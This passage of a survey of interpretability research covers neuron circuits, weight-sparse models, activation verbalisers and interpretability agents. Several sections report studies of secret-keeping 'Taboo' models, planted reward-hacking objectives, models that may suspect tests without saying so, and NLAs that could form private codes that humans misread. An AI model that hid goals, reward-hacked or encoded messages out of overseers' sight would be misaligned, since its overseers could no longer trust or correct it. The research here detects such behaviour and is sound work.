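Transcoders take a lot of computing to train, but Ameisen and colleagues considered this worthwhile partly because the resulting graphs were simpler than ones made from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoder features put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Those comparisons used the output of a layer of neurons after the model had mixed the activations together. Arora and colleagues used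 each neuron's own activation, before the mixing, and needed about a hundredth as many parts for a circuit.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that require a singular or plural verb, such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" rather than "likes". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the highest, and replaced the others with their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's performance the circuit preserved:

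faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is an average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.8 and the ablated model 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The team also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should leave the model unable to choose the right verb form.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than those made of sparse autoencoder features. The gap closed when the team switched to RelP, a method that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the given prompt. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the team's setup. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

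Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, Anthropic had found features for Texas as an intermediate step, and replacing them with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons in Llama that do similar work, such as turning a city into its state, and altering these neurons could change the answer.

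This approach avoids the work of training a transcoder and leaves no unexplained error nodes. It also makes the automatic neuron labels described earlier more useful, since Transluce, where Arora and Wu did this work, had already labelled every neuron in the same Llama model. However, a short list of neurons can still be hard to understand, since many of them may be polysemantic, and 200 are a lot to check by hand.

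### Training models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to understand. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

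Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a fixed standard. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to describe completely. One neuron in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Each node in this circuit is a single neuron or one channel within an attention head. The 68 edges that ACDC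 found in GPT-2 small join much larger parts, so the two edge counts are not comparable.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. If this explanation is right, a very long list should lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. The team tested this, and the model made the predicted mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests the finding is not limited to sparse models.

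At a fixed size, models with fewer non-zero weights predict text less accurately. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, so the comparison of circuit sizes matches the models on ability but not on computing. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

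The team also tried to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into a dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

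Sparse models may allow even finer explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used as a control.

### The work left for people

| Tool | Work it removes | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|
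| ACDC | Patching connections one by one | Choosing the task, comparison prompts and threshold; explaining each part |
| Attribution patching | Nearly all the model runs | The same choices; patching important parts to check the estimates; explaining each part |
| Attribution graphs | Finding the features and connections active on a prompt | Naming and grouping features; testing the explanation; working out why the model attends where it does |
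| Neuron-level tracing | Training a transcoder | Naming and testing the neurons |
| Weight-sparse training | Untangling much of the overlap between concepts | Removing leftover nodes; naming and testing the rest; checking whether dense models work the same way |

The weight-sparse models give the best indication of how long it takes to explain a circuit once the search for it is nearly finished. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked especially simple, and still spent about a researcher-day on each. They removed unnecessary nodes the program had left in, worked out what the remaining nodes did, and tested their descriptions by patching. A circuit of 200 neurons in an ordinary model could take much longer.

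After finding the right parts, a researcher also has to work out which experiment would explain them. ACDC can identify the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit and show that they connect to the name movers, but someone has to think of the test that separates names from positions. Conmy and colleagues left automating this step to future research.

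## Models trained to translate activations into words

With circuit tools, people still have to explain each component. Another family of methods instead uses a second language model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation vector in words. This vector is the subject model's whole list of numbers for one token at one layer. For "The capital of France is", a good description of the vector at "is" might mention France and include a prediction that a city's name comes next. This could save a great deal of time if the descriptions are true, because nobody has to collect examples or design an experiment first.

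### From Patchscopes to Activation Oracles

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a way to translate activations into words without training. Researchers copy an activation vector from the subject model and insert it into a second run, often of the same model, on a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the vector represents Paris, the model should continue with "Paris". However, the model was not trained to interpret vectors inserted this way.

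LatentQA trains a verbaliser to answer questions about a subject model from that model's activation vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a commercial language model writes the training examples. Each example includes a prompt that gives the subject model some property, a question about that property, and the right answer. The prompt might tell the subject model to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone.

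Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider range of questions. They added seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and a second task, predicting up to 20 tokens before or after those that produced the vectors. This second task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Training on about a million examples took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion.

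The user's question to the oracle includes a placeholder for each activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds v to the oracle's own vector h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it.

The team tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 "Taboo" models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. It needed only one direct question, while the earlier methods used hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps. But on one of the three kinds of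 secret tested, prompting the subject model worked better than the oracle.

### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and Activation Oracles can learn only from examples where researchers already know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one network to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. They call the two networks together a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

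One of their examples starts with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which Claude Opus 4.6 has to follow with a rhyme. The process has four steps:

1. The team records the activation vector h at the line break, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, which began as a copy of the subject model, receives a fixed prompt with h in place of one token. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. In this case, z described a humorous verse and repeatedly predicted that it would end with "rabbit".
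3. The reconstructor, which began as a copy of the subject model's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs a rebuilt vector AR(z). It never receives h or the original line.
4. A program measures the squared distance between h and AR(z).

Training reduces the average of that distance over many texts:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The reconstructor's weights change to bring AR(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes an explanation more likely when it leads to a smaller distance. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

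FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. Suppose, for example, that h is (0.8, 0.6) and AR(z) is (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance between them is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the squared distance averages 0.08 across all texts, and would average 0.40 if the guess were always h̄, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8.

This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser produced garbled text while the FVE rose. The team therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both networks on these guesses usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty to keep the verbaliser from drifting too far from its initial style.

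### Evidence that the explanations are useful

To test whether the rabbit explanation described a real plan, the team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's vector at the line break. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the attempts worked as intended. But the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may only have made that word more likely.

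Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the altered state influences the answer, but argue that it could represent the instructions rather than a belief about the reward.

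The explanations also helped to show why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user referred to vodka, the first obvious clue. This led the team to suspect, and later find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

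On tests with known answers, the explanations usually became more informative with training, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on questions about a text's properties rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the text itself would probably also answer these questions well. The team also found that the explanations agreed strongly with sparse autoencoder features, but this was hard to measure precisely because the explanations were more specific than the features' labels.

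The team also returned to the model with a planted objective, which had learned to exploit flaws in reward models. AI agents with an NLA identified the objective without training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the invented flaws. Using that information is legitimate in an audit, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the NLA's output came from the activation vectors. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When agents could search the documents that described the flaws, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

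In safety tests, researchers want to know whether a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether any of the explanations for those tokens mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts had such an explanation on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never said it might be in a test. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The rate on evaluations fell or stayed the same when the team made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would give the same results, whether or not the model believed it was in a test.

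### Guesses based on the input

A verbaliser could also succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activation vector and answering with facts it learned in its own training. If the text mentions France, the verbaliser can output that the currency is the euro whether or not the subject model represented that fact.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by comparing two verbalisation methods with the same language model given only the text and the question. They used six kinds of question, such as naming a country's currency.

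| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Because the questions could be answered by reading the text, a high score on them is not evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything about the subject model's processing. Li and colleagues then trained a network to rebuild the text from Llama's activation vectors. An ordinary copy of Llama, answering from the rebuilt text, also had an average accuracy of 0.64. In further experiments, the verbaliser had knowledge that the subject model lacked, and its answers often came from that knowledge.

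The Taboo models provide a better test because the secret word is in their weights and not in the prompt, so the oracle could not find it by rebuilding the prompt. The oracle also learned from the original model, which had no secret. Its score of 21% is therefore evidence that it read something from the activation vectors, although it was wrong most of the time. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a Taboo model's activation vectors and the original model's, which should remove much of what the two have in common. NLAs recovered the secret word from these differences for most of the Taboo models.

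*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The wording of the question also makes them hard to evaluate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes of wording moved scores by up to 10%. They prefer NLAs for open-ended investigation partly because NLAs aren't asked a question that could suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, may only give a plausible guess.

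### False claims with high scores

NLAs also make many false claims about the text, and these are easy to check. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Using only an explanation, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims. One NLA that Lek and colleagues trained themselves produced three different wrong names from a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

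This measure is somewhat harsh, because a correct claim about the model's plans may have no support in the text. But it's hard to trust claims that nobody can check when so many of the checkable ones are wrong. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, the explanations became more informative but less accurate as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level in their own models.

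*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) showed that the reconstruction score depends little on whether the descriptions are true. Zhang and Turner trained one NLA in the usual way and another that began with deliberately false descriptions. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second's claims were still implausible. The false descriptions had usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to produce the high score. An NLA that began with only the paragraph about the final token reached 0.67.

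Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every starting description with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. So a claim that survives training probably helps the reconstructor, but it may still be false.

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reconstructor making a single best guess. If an activation vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the average of left and right is still zero, so the best guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector and has it remove the noise. If the copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" helps the reconstructor choose right.

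| Subject model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Right continuation, standard NLA | Right continuation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 96% | 95% |

Flow-NLA kept nearly all the useful information and made fewer unsupported claims, but they were still the majority.

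Readers of an explanation must also be able to tell a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with the reconstructor as the judge. In all 320 comparisons, an explanation produced a closer match to its activation vector than an explanation of another conversation did. But it beat a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60% of the time (35 cases, standard error 7 points). Denamganaï assumed that the original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues, however, found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for that model were unsupported, so many comparisons may have been between two false statements, which no judge could tell apart.

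Experiments on the subject model can test some of the claims that cannot be checked by reading the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a set of claims, each predicting that a particular edit to a prompt will change the model's behaviour. In one case, renaming two parameters of a function from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. A claim counts as true if the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change is at most 15 points.

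### Testing for a private code

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people would misread. For example, the verbaliser might write "silver" whenever an object was gold, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "silver" as gold. The FVE would be high, but a human reader would get the colour wrong every time.

If the explanations depended on exact wording, rewriting them should make the reconstruction much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. Denamganaï also found that paraphrasing did little damage. These results make a code based on unusual wording or word order unlikely, but a code that relies on a word like "silver" could survive, because a careful paraphrase would keep that word.

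In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a different control, replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. Dingeto built small models that read stories made from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard training runs, the NLAs came to rely on false wording as a code. With the separate reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still helped, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

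Dingeto found a different weakness in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. The test misses many claims that do matter, so the real share is probably higher. But reconstruction stayed good after paraphrasing, while hiding the main content words made it much worse, which suggests that it depended on the general subject of the text.

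Dingeto's remedy is to train the subject model so that simple linear classifiers, called probes, can read chosen facts from its activations. Developers can then use a probe to check the verbaliser's claims independently. On the small language model Pythia-160M, probes scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. However, developers would have to retrain the subject model and decide in advance which facts to check.

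### Reading one moment

Verbalisers are most useful for finding a hypothesis quickly. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The team still needed a slower method to check this, and confirmed it with an attribution graph.

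The team recommends paying more attention to general themes than to details, and to claims that recur at several tokens, since these are more often true. Checking several tokens takes more reading and computing. At 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens, and the team considers longer conversations impractical. Training also takes a lot of computing. The main stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, and an NLA covers only one layer.

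Even an accurate explanation describes only the activation at one layer and one position in one text. A neuron's role depends on how it responds across many texts and how it affects the rest of the network. Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracles to accept the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature, which stays the same across texts. But when they tried training the oracles to explain features, the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity.

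An activation vector also combines the outputs of many attention heads and neurons. In the sentence about John and Mary, a verbaliser's translation of the activation at "to" might correctly give "Mary" as the next word, but a researcher would still have to use patching to find the heads responsible.

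## Agents that run their own experiments, tested against known answers and experts

With circuit tools and verbalisers, people still have to design the experiments that explain a component. Interpretability agents try to do this themselves. An agent forms a hypothesis about a component, chooses an experiment and revises the hypothesis based on the result, repeating these steps until it reaches a conclusion.

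One early example is MAIA, an agent for studying vision models, published in 2024 by a team that included MIT researchers. Earlier systems used language models to interpret the results of experiments that people had chosen. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) credit the MAIA team with showing that an agent can also design the experiments and use the results to refine its hypotheses.

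### One round of an agent's work

Haklay and colleagues built an agent for language models and published part of its record for one component, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the three name movers, which copy the indirect object's name to the output. The agent consists of Claude Opus 4.1 with written instructions and four tools. It can look up the position of each token, see where a head attends, patch a component's output, and apply the logit lens. The logit lens estimates which next token a component favours by treating its output h as if it were the model's final list of numbers:

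p = softmax(W × LN(h))

LN rescales h, W holds the weights that give every possible next token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities p.

At the start, the agent received 20 example sentences, with attention and logit-lens results for ten of them. Its first round had three steps:

1. It summarised the results. At the final "to", the head gave Joseph 81% of its attention when Gregory was the giver, and Ryan 87% when Kenneth was. The logit lens often gave the attended name a probability above 0.9.
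2. It listed five hypotheses. The head might find the recipient of a gift, find whoever is not acting (whatever the verb), pick the first person named in a pair, attend to a fixed part of the sentence, or combine meaning with grammar.
3. It designed new experiments and stated the purpose of each. It wrote sentences with other verbs, such as "Sarah talked to", changed the order of the names, and added a third person. It also planned to patch in the head's output from a sentence with different names.

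These experiments can distinguish between several of the hypotheses. A head that handles only giving should fail on sentences with "talked to", and a head that attends to a fixed position should pick the giver when the names swap places.

After further rounds, the agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not performing the action and promotes that person's name. Patching the head had lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, and the head did not do the same for the names of companies or other non-human entities.

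This is close to the published account but overstates the head's role. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The agent could not repeat the path patching that revealed this division of work, because its patching tool measured changes in the model's answer, not in another head's attention. The agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than a particular name, although the logit lens had shown the head promoting particular names. It then offered an evolutionary explanation for the head's behaviour that none of its experiments had tested.

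### Components with known functions

It is hard to tell how serious such errors are when the only standard is another explanation, so some tests use components whose function is known in advance. In FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, an agent has to describe functions in words without seeing how they work inside. But in a circuit, a component's role also depends on the parts around it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a separate benchmark for circuits, AgenticInterpBench.

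Khan and colleagues started from an existing collection of small transformers with known circuits. Each began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting, and a compiler then converted the program into a transformer. Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so the collection's developers trained a more natural transformer to match the compiled one part by part, penalizing it if anything outside the circuit contributed to the answer. Khan and colleagues then traced 163 components in 84 circuits back to the programs and wrote down each component's role.

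One program calculates what share of the letters so far are x. Given c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the trained transformer, the first layer of neurons detects each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the detections. An agent receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs. It has to assign each component one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out what the whole circuit computes.

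The team's own agent, HyVE, studies one component at a time. It writes code to record the component's activations, proposes a role, and writes more code to test the proposal by ablation or patching. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in total. It sees the role labels only after testing, so they can't influence its hypotheses. The team ran HyVE with four language models.

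| Language model | Right role label | Description score (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the team kept the lower grade. Two people who graded a sample mostly agreed with the models. The descriptions are a harder test than the labels, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The best average score for descriptions was 0.59, slightly above the 0.5 an agent would get if every description were partly right.

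### Where the loop breaks down

On a sample of 17 components, the three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most of their problems came in testing those hypotheses. Human raters scored each experiment plan from 0 to 2 according to whether it would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41 and Claude's 1.24. But nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its good plans produced no result, while Claude's code usually ran.

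An experiment plan can look reasonable and still not test the hypothesis. In one task, the model marks words as spam, and its first layer of neurons detects spam words one at a time. HyVE guessed that these neurons combine information from earlier words. It planned to patch the layer, ablate one neuron and see whether performance fell. A fall would show that the neurons matter, but not whether they use earlier words.

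To measure how much the testing contributed, Khan and colleagues also removed it and kept HyVE's first hypothesis. The share of circuits whose task HyVE identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model, and role labels got 4 to 7 points worse for the commercial models. HyVE could therefore have reached most of its right answers through observation and a good guess. The tests still matter to a researcher who doesn't have the answers, because without them it is hard to tell which guesses are good.

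Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, attempted 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It used the same language model as HyVE and identified just as many tasks (77%), but it tested the subject model by intervening on it in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

The last experiment used a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. Some of the circuit's ten components look important under the logit lens but have little effect when researchers alter them. The team used interventions to establish reference roles for the components, and three people judged HyVE's descriptions. With Claude, eight were right and two partly right. With GPT-5.4, six were right, three partly right and one wrong. With Gemini, which had written the best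 descriptions on the benchmark, seven were wrong, often because it treated a logit-lens signal as evidence of a causal effect. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's poor result here is a reason to doubt that success on small artificial circuits carries over to real ones.

### What one extra tool adds

An agent's result depends on both its language model and its tools. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by giving the same agent, GPT-5, different information. The agent had to find out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. Each model had been fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice, or number sequences that instil a preference for cats.

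Their tool compares the fine-tuned model with the original. It runs both on 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the difference between their activation vectors at one of the middle layers:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The tool calculates δ separately for each of the first five tokens and translates it into words with a version of Patchscopes. It also adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, a technique called steering. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered cat-loving model started writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

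All the agents saw the model's ordinary answers to 20 requests, and most could also send prompts to both models. Another language model, which had the right answer, graded their conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details, such as a particular false baking temperature.

| Information given to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
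|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The tool clearly helped, and an agent with access to it needed far fewer prompts. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference, so access to the tool mattered more than the choice between these two models. Still, most conclusions lacked the details needed for a grade of 4.

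The tool works because narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace. An agent with this tool would probably do much worse on a commercial model, which developers train on far more varied data.

According to Minder and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built agents in 2025 that carry out whole audits of language models. On models with deliberately planted flaws, the agents uncovered a hidden goal, built behavioural tests and found other worrying behaviour. The task resembles the exercise in which human teams searched for a planted objective. If the flaws come from narrow training, however, they may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident, which is a reason for caution about agents tested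 on planted problems.

Other agents use the tools covered earlier. *Circuit Oracle* (2026) describes a group of agents that answer questions about a model by following the connections in its attribution graphs, which otherwise takes experts hours. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) raises doubts about tools that need training. Its agent, HARP, searches a database for relevant samples, forms hypotheses and tests them with linear probes. Without training, it reportedly did better than activation oracles and agents with sparse autoencoders, including at drawing out secrets.

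### An agent, a one-shot tool and human experts

Repeated testing might also improve explanations of single features. NeuronScope and the four-round agent whose costs appeared earlier both revise their explanations through repeated testing. Parkhamchuk and Payne made a more direct comparison in a project for SPAR, an AI safety research programme, by scoring an agent, a one-shot tool and human experts on the same features.

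They first checked explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. They wanted each explanation to cover most of a feature's activations in one or two short sentences, allow for weak activations and edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

Of the 50 explanations, 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input text when the feature seemed to be about the model's next word. Two were wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in u. The last three were hard to read, including one that took 89 words to describe information about time in formal announcements of events.

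Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these problems. It could sample weak activations, write new texts to test a hypothesis, check which tokens a feature promotes, and steer the model. One feature appeared to respond to the word "video", so the agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that the feature represents recorded evidence. Delphi had explained another feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to television-related nouns.

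Explanations of 27 features were scored with detection, fuzzing and a third test based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic explanations and was also the judge. The human experts could use Neuronpedia, try their own prompts and steer the model.

| Test | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
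| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The agent came close to Delphi but did not beat it. The experts averaged 14 points less than the agent, almost entirely because of their lower detection and fuzzing scores.

The experts may have written poor explanations, or the tests may have scored good ones too low. Individual cases suggest that the tests were at least part of the problem. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The human explanation covers every text that Delphi's does, so if the extra phrases also activate the feature, the judge must have misapplied the human explanation.

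A human explanation of another feature, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%. An uninformative explanation should score about 50%, so the judge was wrong more often than right when using this one. Yet Parkhamchuk and Payne found it accurate when they tested it by hand. A third explanation, that the model was about to produce something related to applications, scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. A claim about the next word does little to help a judge decide whether the current text activates the feature.

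This doesn't prove that the human explanations were better, because the researchers judged them by their own criteria. An explanation so heavily qualified that a language model misapplies it might confuse people too. A fairer test would be to give all three explanations to people who had never seen the features and have them predict activations on new texts.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect a ceiling on the scores, because many features may have no accurate one-sentence description. The best explanations averaged 91.6% for features that got at least half of their total activation from a single token, but 76.7% for features that got less than a tenth that way. Neither Delphi nor the agent had reached the ceiling, though, since a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both. Part of the script's advantage may be luck, because the highest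 of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

The scores also shaped how the agent worked. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. On one feature, the agent tested four theories, then spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation to gain 2%. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed a feature's effect on the output, because doing so did not raise its scores. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one.

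The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, roughly 7 to 30 times the 5.6 cents per neuron that GPT-4's explanations cost in 2023. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report how long the agent or the experts took per feature, so their study can't show which was faster.

### Published explanations as the answer key

Circuits in ordinary models have no known answer, so researchers often compare an agent's explanations with those in published papers. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuits, ranging from eight attention heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a role in the original paper. For comparison, they also had Claude explain each component in one attempt from a fixed set of experimental results.

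The agent made about 14 tool calls per component but did only about as well as the one-shot version. Neither consistently matched the experts, though both came fairly close. The team also found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

The published accounts can be wrong or incomplete, so an agent can lose marks for a correct description. One paper describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the team checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The team also found heads in LLaMA-7B that did not clearly match their published labels.

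Language models may also have been trained on the papers. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without tools, it correctly listed the name movers and S-inhibition heads by layer and number, but added two wrong heads to another group. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, but attributed the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. This kind of memorisation is easy to miss, because Claude's analysis never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still contained mistakes.

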